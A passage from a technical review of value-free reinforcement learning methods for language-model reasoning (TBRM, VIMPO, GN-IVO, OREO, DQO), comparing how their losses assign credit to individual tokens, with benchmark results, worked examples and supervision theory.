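at every position, which is just the final error again. The extra targets contain no new information and only make the updates larger for early tokens, which enter more of the running totals. With the squared loss they made no real difference. With cross-entropy, where the same error affects the loss differently at each position, they made performance much worse.

Training with measured values improved performance significantly. Cohen and colleagues obtained the values with Pivotal Token Search, a procedure from Microsoft's Phi-4 technical report. It estimates the success probability at the midpoint of a trace by sampling completions, then repeats this on any half whose two ends differ enough in estimated success, so most of the sampling goes to places where the outcome was decided. They annotated 50,000 traces, a quarter of the training data, sampling ten completions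 at each token the search visited. They then trained the implied values at those tokens towards the estimates.

A control run that treated completions from the same search as ordinary traces, each with only its final mark, did no better than the baseline. So the gain came from pooling ten outcomes into one number and attaching it to a particular token. If the values the policy implied at those tokens had already been right, the measured values would have had nothing to correct.

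### TBRM in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Every batch consisted of fresh samples from the current policy. The method could in principle learn from stored traces, and its convergence guarantee covers them, but these experiments did not try it. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the scores were:

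| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM leads by about one point in each like-for-like comparison, but not on every benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the 7B model scored 25.4% with PPO and 24.1% with single-response TBRM. TBRM also used its own learning rates, at least twice the one used for PPO's policy, while the baselines mostly kept recommended settings. This difference in settings could easily produce a one-point lead.

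The gains in memory and speed are clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO, because it had no value network to train, and ran 1.3 times as fast. It was 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses per prompt, but its average score was about one point lower.

### Average success in place of the soft value

A value-free method that already samples several responses per prompt has a convenient number to hand, their mean reward. That number estimates ordinary expected reward, not the soft value. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, rebuilt the equation around the ordinary value. For the policy that solves their version,

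βℓ_t − β KL(s_t) = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where KL(s_t) is the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. Subtracting it makes the left side average 0 over the policy's own choices, as an ordinary advantage must. VIMPO adds this up over a trace and squares the difference between the total and R minus the group's mean reward. No gradient passes through the KL term, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by changing its whole distribution and not the probabilities of the tokens it wrote.

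Using the ordinary value instead of the soft value changes the optimal policy. In the two-step example at β = 0.1, a policy that satisfies this equation finishes correctly more than 99.9% of the time after either opening. The ordinary values of the two openings are then almost equal, and the good opening keeps a probability of 0.500. At the soft optimum its probability is 0.800, because recovering from a bad opening requires a larger departure from the reference model, and the soft value penalizes that departure. Under VIMPO, a good opening receives credit only while the policy still often fails after a bad one.

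In addition to the squared loss, Kang and colleagues use the left side of the equation as the advantage in a PPO-style update. This update does not use the reward directly. It pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved from the reference model, so the squared loss has to set that direction. Training still worked without the update, but it was slower, and the policy stayed much closer to the reference.

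Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 54,400 mathematics problems, drawing eight fresh samples per prompt. VIMPO averaged 39.5% over four benchmarks, and the better of two GRPO versions averaged 37.4%. When they flipped a quarter of the marks at random during training, the gap widened, with averages of 35.9% and 32.2%. They suggest that keeping the reward out of the PPO-style update protects it from bad marks. That is plausible, but they compared whole methods, so the results don't isolate the cause. They also did only one training run per setting.

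Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, also use the mean reward, but they penalise departure from μ, the policy that wrote the latest batch. Their starting objective squares one residual per trace:

η( R − V(x) ) − Σ_t [ log( π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t) ) + KL(s_t) ]

Here η is a step size, V(x) is the mean reward under μ, and KL(s_t) now runs from μ to π. They prove that if this residual is 0 on every trace that μ can generate, it is also 0 at every token. The residual at a token averages 0 over μ's choices of that token, so at any point in a trace, the sum of the residuals so far equals the average final sum over μ's continuations. If the final sum is always 0, every partial sum is 0, and so is every term.

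The loss they actually train with gives up most of this. They replace the residual by its value at the start of each update, R − V(x), which is the same for every token, and scale it as GRPO does. After further approximations, each token also has a weight of

(1 + ε − μ) / (1 + ε − π)

where μ and π now stand for the token's probability at sampling time and at present, and ε is 0.1. If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, its weight is 1.11, where GRPO's would be 2. The weight reflects how far the token's probability has moved since sampling and has no connection with whether the token helped.

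Song and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 16 fresh responses per prompt, and it averaged 50.5% on the AIME exams from 2024 to 2026. Four other methods without a value network reached between 39.5% and 47.4%. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on those same exams, which inflates all of them, but after the last step the new method still led by 49.4% to 45.5%. This is a good result for a reweighted GRPO, but it is hardly evidence about implied values, because the loss used in practice no longer fits any implied values.

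### Letting the prompt's value cancel

DPO avoids the prompt's value by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, extend the comparison to a group of K responses and to unfinished ones. Their method, GN-IVO, picks a random position t and cuts every response in the group there. For each prefix it computes ρ_i, the policy's probability of the prefix divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The loss is

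−Σ_i w_i log( ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j ), with w_i = exp(R_i/β) / Σ_j exp(R_j/β)

The loss is a cross-entropy, rather than a squared error, between shares of the group's reward and shares of the group's implied value. The true value of a prefix is the prompt's value plus β log ρ under the optimal policy. The prompt's value is the same for the whole group, so it cancels out of the shares.

For one right and one wrong finished response, the soft Bellman objective is close to DPO but has a finite target. Its loss is lowest when the total log-ratios of the two responses differ by 1/β, as the soft Bellman equation requires, whereas DPO would keep widening that gap.

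For unfinished responses, w_i comes from a single continuation, so it is informative only when averaged over many samples. Choi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the method recovers the soft value up to a constant for each prompt and position. But the proof uses weights of exp(R_i/β), while the method also divides them by the group's total for stability. That division matters in small groups. If two prefixes lead to a right answer 80% and 40% of the time, then at small β the weights in the proof favour the better prefix by 2 to 1 on average, while the normalised weights favour it by 7 to 3.

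They drew fresh responses in every round, and after each round the updated policy became the new comparison model. For mathematics they trained on MATH and treated each labelled reasoning step as one action. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one attempt per problem, the scores on three of the benchmarks were:

| Method | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.5% | 23.3% | 38.6% |
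| DRO | 55.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| OREO | 55.0% | 16.6% | 38.5% |
| GRPO | 60.0% | 26.6% | 39.2% |
| GN-IVO | 62.5% | 30.0% | 39.8% |

AMC has 40 problems and AIME has 30, so GN-IVO's lead over GRPO is one problem on each. Its lead over OREO is three problems on AMC and four on AIME.

A more detailed comparison used three text-generation tasks scored by reward models. GN-IVO with prefixes beat a version that compared only finished responses in five of six cases. The largest gain was on helpful-assistant replies, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama's reward rose from 2.56 to 3.37. OREO did worse than DRO in all six cases, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a value network that is accurate at every token. Each score comes from the best of three runs, chosen using the test set, and OREO learned without the group of responses per prompt that GN-IVO had. OREO was also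 designed to learn from stored data, but it did not do so here.

Choi and colleagues consider their method better suited to fresh samples, because fixed datasets with K responses per prompt are rare. That isn't much of an obstacle for reasoning problems, because the OREO dataset had ten solutions to each problem and one round of GN-IVO could use it unchanged.

### Whether a policy can judge future success

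A value network predicts whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. It may do this even when the solution is unlike any in training and the mistake is several lines back. The implied value is a running total of how much the policy favoured each token when it was written. If the policy did not disfavour a bad step at that point, the total didn't fall, and it cannot later fall for every continuation. This is because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1 at every state, so its log-ratios can't all be negative, and at least one continuation must keep the value the same or raise it. A value network that detects an earlier contradiction can lower its estimate for every continuation at once. This is the most serious objection to doing without a value network.

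Suppose that in the two-step example at β = 1 the policy hasn't learned the difference between the openings and still gives each a probability of 0.5. After the bad opening its implied value is 0.620, but the true value is 0.295. For both final totals to match the reward, the log-ratio would have to be 0.380 for a right finish and −0.620 for a wrong one, but the probabilities of the two finishes would then add up to 0.72 instead of 1. After the good opening they would add up to 1.28. The final errors can't vanish until the log-ratios of the openings change, and this is how a model learns about openings from a loss on whole traces. For this to work, the store has to contain several endings for each opening, or the policy has to generalise across different solutions that take the same kind of wrong turn.

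Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that value functions which generalise accurately are hard to learn, and give this as a reason to estimate the prompt's value by sampling. This is as much an objection to OREO's network as to SPO. Cohen and colleagues reply that a log-ratio only has to reflect whether a token was better than its alternatives, which should be easier to learn than the overall probability of success.

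The experimental evidence is mixed. GN-IVO's results against OREO favour implied values, and TBRM's results against PPO slightly favour them too. The pivotal-token runs are evidence against the view, because measured values improved a policy that was supposed to contain them already. VIMPO has not been tested against a method with a learned value, and Kang and colleagues think such a test would be most useful in domains where value estimates at each step may matter more than in mathematics.

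All of these runs could also correct errors in a way that training on a fixed store cannot. A policy that overrates an opening will write it more often and fail, and the new failures then lower the opening's value. Training only on stored traces produces no new failures, so the error stays unless the store already contains such failures.

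## How much each loss tells the model about individual tokens

Losses with very different formulas can reach zero for exactly the same policies. A comparison of whole-trace and per-token objectives therefore needs to cover both which policies satisfy them and how training on them changes a policy that doesn't yet satisfy them.

### The same policies have zero loss

Suppose a policy satisfies the whole-trace equation on a stored trace:

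V(s_0) + β Σ_i ℓ_i = R

where ℓ_i is again the log-ratio of token i. Define the value at every later state as the running sum

V(s_t) = V(s_0) + β Σ_(i<t) ℓ_i

This is the running sum that Cohen and colleagues use in SPO, so the soft Bellman equation already holds at every token before the last. The rest of the derivation is original. At the last token, the whole-trace equation reduces to V(s_t) = R − βℓ_t, which is the soft Bellman equation because the value of a finished trace is 0. Conversely, adding up the per-token equations gives the whole-trace equation.

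A squared whole-trace loss and a squared per-token loss are zero for the same policies on any set of traces, if the value network can represent the running sum. The sum depends only on the text so far, so traces that share an opening never require two different values at the same state. A robot that can reach one position by two routes might need two values there. Any advantage the per-token loss has in assigning credit must come from the limits of the value network, which cannot represent every running sum, or from the path training takes.

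### Two traces leave the credit open

The two-step example shows how much freedom remains. Suppose β = 1 and the store holds only two traces, one with the good opening and a right answer, and the other with the bad opening and a wrong answer. The numbers below are original calculations.

One policy that fits both traces keeps the reference model's probabilities for the finishes and assigns all the credit to the opening. It raises the probability of the good opening from 0.5 to 0.731, which gives log-ratios of 0.380 for the good opening and −0.620 for the bad one. Adding a prompt value of 0.620 gives totals of 1 and 0, so the whole-trace loss is zero. Every per-token residual is also zero if the values are 1 after the good opening and 0 after the bad one. But the optimal probability of the good opening is 0.639, and the true values after the good and bad openings are 0.865 and 0.295.

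Many other policies fit equally well. Even with the prompt's value fixed at the correct 0.620, the good opening can have any probability from 0.585 to 0.785, as long as the probabilities of the finishes compensate. If the prompt's value can also vary, the good opening can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The training path determines which of these policies results. Suppose OREO's value network learns quickly and can store a separate value for each state. It soon learns 1 after the good opening and 0 after the bad one, because it has seen no other outcomes. The residuals at the finishes are then zero, so the finishes don't change, and training ends at 0.731. Small gradient steps on the whole-trace loss, with the prompt's value fixed at 0.620, end at about 0.72 because they also shift the finishes a little. The learned value does marginally worse here because it is fitted to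 only the same two marks and therefore values good openings as if they always succeeded.

The other two traces remove the ambiguity. On a trace with the good opening and a wrong answer, the policy that put all the credit on the opening ends with a running total of 1, but the mark is 0. With all four traces in the store, the whole-trace equation gives each trace's probability in terms of the prompt's value. The four probabilities must sum to 1, so the prompt's value must be 0.620 and the probability of the good opening must be 0.585 + 0.054 = 0.639. If the prompt's value is already known, as when SPO estimates it by sampling, the third trace is enough to remove the ambiguity.

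A real vocabulary allows tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and a store contains continuations for only a few of them. Some of this freedom therefore always remains, and the result depends on the gradient and on how the network generalises.

### The weight each loss puts on a token

Each loss updates the policy by multiplying the gradient of every token's log-probability by some number, the token's weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely. Before the first update, all log-ratios are 0 and the weights are simple. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

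| Loss | Weight on token t |
|---|---|
| Whole-response squared loss | R − V(prompt) |
| DPO | +½ in the preferred response, −½ in the rejected one |
| OREO, and DQO with λ = 1 | R − V(s_t) |
| One-token target | V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t), or R − V(s_t) at the last token |

The losses in the first two rows give every token in a response the same weight. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about DPO and attributes DPO's bias towards longer responses to their greater total weight. Even with equal weights, some tokens change more than others, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of that token. Most of the change therefore goes to choices about which the model was unsure.

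DPO weights every token in a response equally, except when both responses in a pair begin with the same tokens. The gradients from those shared tokens are equal and opposite, so they cancel exactly, and only the tokens after the responses diverge have any effect. Step-DPO, one of several methods that *GAW-PO* (2026) reviews, uses this deliberately by pairing the first wrong step in a failed solution with a correct step from the same point. Two solutions sampled independently usually diverge within a sentence, so ordinary pairs gain little from the cancellation.

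Other methods change the weights directly. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) scores the tokens of wrong solutions and gives more weight to those that seem to have caused the failure. It leaves correct solutions unscored, on the grounds that encouraging some of their tokens could penalise other valid ones. TIS-DPO weights each token using the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting models give it. These methods use information beyond the marks, such as another model's estimates or the location of an error. Weights computed before training may also go out of date. *Se-DPO* recomputes its weights as the model learns because the tokens with the largest implied rewards change during a run.

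### A failed solution, segment by segment

Ji and colleagues published the values that DQO's value network gave to one failed solution, so we can compare the weights on real text. Gemma was given a GSM8K problem in which Jorge has as many baseball cards as Matias, Matias has 6 fewer than Carlos, and Carlos has 20. The correct total is 48. Gemma defined x as the number of cards Jorge and Matias each have and y as Carlos's number, then wrote x = y. It then derived a contradiction and answered 0.

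Ji and colleagues split the solution at blank lines, read off the value at the end of each segment and judged each segment by hand. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations from their values, with R = 0. The OREO column applies to the first token of each segment, and the one-step column treats the segment as a single action.

| Segment | Judged | Value before | Value after | OREO, or DQO with λ = 1 | One-step target |
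|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the facts | Right | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.60 | +0.07 |
| Heading for the equations | Right | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.67 | +0.13 |
| Defines x and y | Right | 0.80 | 0.67 | −0.80 | −0.13 |
| Writes x = y and two more equations | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.67 | −0.57 |
| Heading for the substitution | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Derives 0 = 6, a contradiction | Wrong | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | +0.47 |
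| Concludes there is no solution | Wrong | 0.47 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −0.29 |
| Answers 0 | Wrong | 0.18 | – | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The opening heading is missing because Ji and colleagues give no value for the prompt. The weights leave out the log-ratio terms, as if the policy had not yet changed, although the values come from a trained network. The weights therefore illustrate the rule and do not come from an actual update.

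The value network's estimate correctly fell from 0.67 to 0.10 across the segment with the mistake. But OREO's weight on that segment is −0.67, the same as on the harmless heading two segments earlier, and the correct definitions of x and y have the most negative weight of all. In any failed trace, R − V(s_t) is most negative on the tokens written when the solution was going best. In a correct trace that recovers from a mistake, it is most positive on the tokens written when the solution was going worst. In the two-step example, the bad opening gets a weight of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 when the final answer is right.

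A whole-response loss would give every token the same weight, which would be −0.60 if the prompt's value was about 0.60, like the value after the opening heading. The two losses differ most just after the mistake, where OREO gives the next two segments almost no weight because the value network already predicted failure, while a whole-response loss still gives them the full negative weight. On this trace, the explicit value therefore mainly reduces the penalty on what follows the error and doesn't help the correct steps before it.

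The one-step target comes much closer to what a teacher would mark. Its largest penalty, −0.57, falls on the segment with the mistake, and the facts and the first heading receive small rewards. However, it depends entirely on the value network. The jump from 0.00 to 0.47 gives a large reward to the contradiction, which Ji and colleagues judged wrong. Reaching a contradiction might help a model correct its equations, but this model didn't correct them, and the jump may be an error. The fourth segment of the table also contains two correct equations, y = x + 6 and y = 20, which the values at the segment's ends can't separate from x = y.

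### What averaging repairs

The push against correct early steps is a fault of the single trace. Over many continuations from the same point, the average of R − V(s_t) is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. That is the one-step target with exact values. (At the start of training, the best-fitting values are plain success rates, and the printed values look like success rates too. At the β of 0.03 that Wang and colleagues use, a soft value of 0.60 would mean that the reference model succeeds about twice in a million attempts.)

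The estimated success rate rises from 0.67 to 0.80 after the heading for the equations. Four in five continuations would succeed and give the heading a weight of +0.33, and the fifth would fail and give it −0.67. The average weight is +0.13, which is correct. But individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.40, so it takes about 40 continuations from this point for the average to be two standard errors above zero, and a typical store has only one.

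A network can combine evidence about a token from many problems. Thousands of GSM8K solutions contain similar headings, and if these appear about equally often in right and wrong solutions, the updates that raise and lower their probability mostly cancel. The network can also learn to distinguish a mistake that recurs across many problems from the correct text around it. DPO can learn token-level credit in the same way, which may be why the summarisation model of Rafailov and colleagues gave low scores to false details after training on whole-response comparisons. An unusual step that occurs in only one stored solution doesn't provide this repeated evidence.

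*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* instead creates the missing continuations during training.

SRPO, a method from a 2026 paper, restarts the model several times from one partial solution and compares the results. The shared prefix receives no gradient, so a failure after the restart cannot count against the steps before it. A developer limited to fixed traces can't generate these restarts. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states the underlying limit: when only outcomes are graded, any test of whether a step was correct has to rely on how that step changes the distribution of outcomes.

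### The average update is the same at first

Averaging also removes most of the difference between the losses at the start of training, according to a derivation original to this report. Suppose the reference model generated the traces and the policy still equals the reference model. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state, whether V(prompt), V(s_t) or zero, then leaves the average update unchanged, as in online training. The whole-response loss, OREO and a one-step target with exact values therefore all push the policy in the same average direction, apart from the effect of OREO's division by trace length.

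For each prompt, DPO's average initial update points in the same direction as those of the other losses. If p is the reference model's success rate on the prompt and every prompt supplies the same number of pairs, DPO's average update is proportional to the other losses' average update divided by p(1 − p). DPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard problems, but on average it divides credit among the tokens of a solution in the same way.

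The difference at this stage is in the noise, and an explicit value doesn't always reduce it. After the good opening in the two-step example, the reference model finishes correctly 80% of the time. The average update to the score of the right finish is 0.16 with either R − V(prompt) or R − V(s_t). Its standard deviation is 0.12 with V(prompt) and 0.24 with V(s_t), because R − V(s_t) puts its largest weight on the rare wrong finish, which already has the largest gradient. The explicit value helps most where the outcome is settled and the remaining tokens hardly matter, as after the mistake in the baseball-card solution.

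This agreement ends once the policy moves away from the model that generated the traces, because the choice of value then also affects the direction of the update, as it does in DRO.

### Shorter-range targets did worse in practice

The third row of the table of weights corresponds to λ = 1 in DQO, and the fourth to λ = 0. When λ is between 0 and 1, the effect of a change in value on an earlier token's weight shrinks by a factor of λ for each position back. With λ = 0.95, the fall of 0.57 at the mistake would add about −0.20 to the weight of a token 20 positions earlier and almost nothing to one 100 positions earlier. If the value network were accurate, this decay should keep the mistake from greatly reducing the weights of correct early steps.

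Ji and colleagues found the opposite. Accuracy dropped quickly as they lowered λ from 1. When Gemma always generated its most likely next token, lowering λ to 0.95 reduced accuracy by 4.31 points on GSM8K (from 64.51% to 60.20%) and 2.30 points on MATH (from 24.90% to 22.60%). That is about 57 fewer problems solved on GSM8K and 115 fewer on MATH. With random sampling, the drops were 4.79 and 2.58 points. The choice of test problems would not easily explain differences this large, but Ji and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs.

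The natural explanation is that the value network was too inaccurate from one token to the next for its differences to be useful, but a missing term could also account for some or all of the loss. The printed formula omits the leftover weight on the whole-trace return. If the training code did too, the weights would add up to only 40% ten tokens from the end, and the value network would learn to predict that even correct solutions were about to fail.

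The version of DQO that worked best does not use the differences between values that make the baseball-card example look persuasive. The fall in the value network's estimate from 0.67 to 0.10 changes the weights of the tokens after the mistake, but the tokens containing the mistake have the same weight they would have had if the estimate had not fallen.

### Outcome marks and step marks in theory

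*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, argues that marking every step is unnecessary, even though single marks are noisy. The paper compares process supervision, where the learner sees a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where it sees only the total. Its method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in a trace add up to its mark. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the filled-in data. For n traces of H steps each, the error in a policy's estimated score grows at most like H^(3/2) and shrinks like 1/√n. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision only by a factor polynomial in H, given adequate coverage.

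Coverage means how much more often the new policy takes an action at a state than the policy that collected the data. Suppose the data policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the first. The ratio is 2 at each step, but 2²⁰, about a million, for the complete trace. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision seemed to need the complete-trace ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that the per-step ratio is enough, and Yuan and colleagues later simplified the proof and improved the bound by a factor of H² for their guarantee on TBRM.

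The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted reward might be too high by 1 at the opening and too low by 1 at the finish, and every total would still be right. But if traces with other openings pass through the same middle state, the finish's error appears in their totals with nothing to cancel it. So when many different traces visit a state, the errors before and after it must be small.

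In text, no two openings lead to the same state, because the state contains the opening. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee becomes much weaker for both and gives little reassurance about a long solution that appears only once in the stored data.

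In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how many extra traces are needed with outcome marks instead of step rewards. When the goal is to maximise the sum of the rewards over H steps, reaching an error of ε with outcome marks takes on the order of H⁴/ε² traces. This is about H times as many as with step rewards, or roughly ten times as many for a ten-step solution. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even with deterministic transitions, two actions per step and good coverage.

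But one wrong step may ruin a mathematical solution, in which case the score is closer to a product over steps than a sum, and is 1 only when every step succeeds. For this objective, Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H traces. If only one sequence of actions succeeds in the 20-step example, random data would contain about one success in a million traces, and the failures would give almost no information about which steps were right. With a mark on every step, a handful of traces would be enough. Language models do far better than random, and a store in which half the solutions are right doesn't have this problem. The result matters for problems that the reference model almost never solves.

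The form of the reward can also affect how many samples learning needs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two steps in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, while the number needed to learn from step rewards grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. For deterministic problems, the paper also gives a simpler algorithm that, like TBRM, fits the sum of a trace's Bellman residuals to its outcome. Both results limit how far the more optimistic theorem extends, though neither shows that language models face the exponential case.

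Jia and colleagues also consider step rewards that have to be estimated from outcomes. They prove that using the advantage of any policy, its Q-value minus its value at that state, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the Q-value itself may lead to a different one. In an original example, opening A guarantees a score of 0.9, while opening B leads to a choice between a finish worth 1 and a finish worth 0, which the current policy picks equally often. B is the better opening for a model that can learn to finish well. But adding up Q-values gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for A and at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for B, because the sum counts the prospect of success twice. Advantages count only the change in expected score at each step, so they add up to 0.9 for A and 1 for B, minus the same starting value, and favour B.

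These are ordinary values, without the KL penalty, but the soft Bellman equation has the same structure. Its soft advantage is β times the optimal log-ratio, and soft advantages also add up without double counting. The theorem on advantages also bounds how much estimation errors can lower the final policy's score. This loss grows with the number of steps and the typical error in the estimated advantage, so the usefulness of a step reward built from a value network depends on how accurately the network evaluates individual steps.

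## Which values judge reasoning steps better

A policy and a value network trained together can each be used to estimate how much a reasoning step helped. The explicit advantage is the change in the value network's estimate over the step, and the implicit advantage is β times the sum of the policy's log-ratios over the step's tokens. The two should agree after perfect training, but Wang and colleagues found cases in models trained with OREO where they differed widely.

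### Two case studies

Wang and colleagues fixed the start of a solution and scored several possible next steps. In a GSM8K problem, one candidate was "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80". The step is wrong although the addition is right, so the mistake must be in which amounts it adds. The explicit value fell from 0.816 to 0.385, an advantage of −0.431, while the implicit advantage was much closer to zero. Both advantages were still higher for the correct alternative. In a harder problem from MATH, only the explicit advantage was higher for the correct step.

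Wang and colleagues read the small implicit change as a weaker ability to tell right steps from wrong ones. But the theory itself predicts a small change. They set β to 0.03, where the soft value is close to 1 + β log p and p is the reference model's success rate. If 0.816 and 0.385 are success rates, the soft values are 0.994 and 0.971, and a policy that had solved the soft Bellman equation perfectly would have an implicit advantage of

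0.03 × log(0.385/0.816) = −0.023

That is about a nineteenth of the explicit one. Multiplying every implicit advantage by the same positive constant would not change which step ranks highest, so the fair test is ranking. On that test, the GSM8K case is a tie and the MATH case counts against the implicit value, though it is only one case.

The two numbers are very unlikely to be optimal soft values, for the same reason that DQO's printed values are. At β = 0.03, they would imply that the reference model succeeds once in 460 attempts before the mistake and about once in 800 million after it, but both reference models in the mathematics experiments solve more than 70% of GSM8K's test problems.

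The network's outputs look much more like the average success rates that its training starts from, and its targets move away from those rates only slowly. At the soft optimum, the remaining log-ratios of a wrong trace would sum to about −32 after this mistake, which would raise its target from 0 to 0.97. A policy that has made the rest of a wrong trace 20 times less likely has raised the target only to 0.09. The network therefore averages targets near 1 and near 0, so its output settles near the share of traces that succeed.

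The gap between the two advantages shows that training had not solved the soft Bellman equation, but the policy was not necessarily the cause. If the success-rate interpretation is right, the explicit value was further from the soft optimum, though it may still have been better for judging reasoning steps.

### Why an implicit value might misjudge a step

One reason is that summing log-ratios also sums the noise in each token. On the same reading, the mistake about Betty's money should lower the sum by 0.75 over a whole sentence. Suppose training has also shifted the log-probability of each of 15 tokens by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, for stylistic reasons unrelated to correctness. The sum of those shifts has a standard deviation of 0.77, about as large as the signal. A value network also makes errors, but it computes each estimate from the whole partial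 solution, so its errors do not accumulate token by token.

Wang and colleagues suggest a different cause, the softmax bottleneck. A language model scores every possible next token by applying one linear layer to a single hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Because the vocabulary is many times larger than that list, the model cannot produce every combination of scores. The value network doesn't have this restriction, because the chosen token is part of its input and passes through every layer.

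This explanation is plausible for a single token but less so for a sentence. When the policy scores the fifth token of a step, the first four are already in its input, so it fully processes every token in the step except the last. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation.

Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to generalisation, and their account has more evidence behind it. To explain why their log-ratio rewards performed poorly under rewording, they calculated how one gradient step on a training pair changes the reward of another response, assuming fixed hidden states.

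A separate head computes the explicit reward from the final hidden state. Training on a preferred and a rejected response raises this reward for another response if its hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Wording affects this change only through the hidden state. For the implicit reward, every pair of tokens from a training response and the other response contributes a term to the change, and the term's sign depends on whether the tokens match. If the two responses mean the same thing in different words, many of these terms can be negative, and training on one can lower the reward of the other.

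In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the implicit rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The implicit models could express the training preferences, so a softmax bottleneck cannot explain this failure.

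The larger experiments are closer to reasoning:

| Training comparisons | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General conversation | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General conversation | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
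| Mathematics | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward models that did well on mathematics were trained on conversation. When Razin and colleagues trained them on mathematics and tested them on another mathematics set, they did little better than chance. A value for reasoning constantly has to score steps whose wording was not in its training data, so the fifth row is the worrying one. However, Razin and colleagues left the scoring of intermediate steps to future work.

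They also ruled out the intuitive explanation that an implicit reward model must learn to solve a problem before it can judge solutions. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit model picked the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but generated no valid cycles.

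### Searching with a value and searching by likelihood

If a value ranks partial solutions well, a model can use it to choose among them while writing. Wang and colleagues tried this with a beam search over reasoning steps, which keeps B partial solutions, samples B next steps for each, and retains the B results with the highest explicit value. They compared it with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. With B = 7, accuracy rose by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K, from 77.3% to about 86%, and by a relative 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

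Beam search requires knowing what text follows from each choice, so it doesn't work in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks whose replies are unknown in advance. Wang and colleagues instead sampled several actions at each turn and took the one with the highest value. Success rates rose quickly as they sampled more actions and levelled off at five per turn.

These gains are good evidence that the explicit value contains useful information about steps. Wang and colleagues also infer that it separates right steps from wrong ones better than the policy does. The comparison with greedy decoding only weakly supports this stronger claim, because greedy decoding considers one path while the search samples 49 candidate steps at a time. A fair comparison would run the same search twice, ranking candidates once by the value network and once by the policy's log-ratios.

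The claim of Rafailov and colleagues that looking for likely text under a DPO model amounts to searching with a value function rests on a short derivation. Consider a search that looks K tokens ahead for the best total of reward and β log π_ref, plus the soft value of the state it reaches. Substituting the soft Bellman equation at each token gives

Σ ( r + β log π_ref ) + V(s_K) = V(s_0) + β Σ log π*

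The prompt is the same for every candidate, so the best continuation is simply the one that the optimal policy finds most likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on their Reddit summaries, using DPO models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred human summaries. Searching with five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five, win rates fell and the summaries became much longer, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They attribute this to over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward, and suggest that ranking candidates written by a separate model, as the V-STaR method does with a DPO-trained judge, may reduce the problem.

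Likelihood search and value-guided search can choose different steps, even with an optimal policy. Suppose the reference model writes a correct step 5% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time, and writes a wrong step 60% of the time and then succeeds 20% of the time. The soft value ranks the correct step higher. But at small β, the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the correct step and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the wrong one, so likelihood search takes the wrong step. An optimal policy would go on to repair the mistake, but a real one may not. Searching by implicit value requires dividing out the reference model's probability and ranking steps by the log-ratio.

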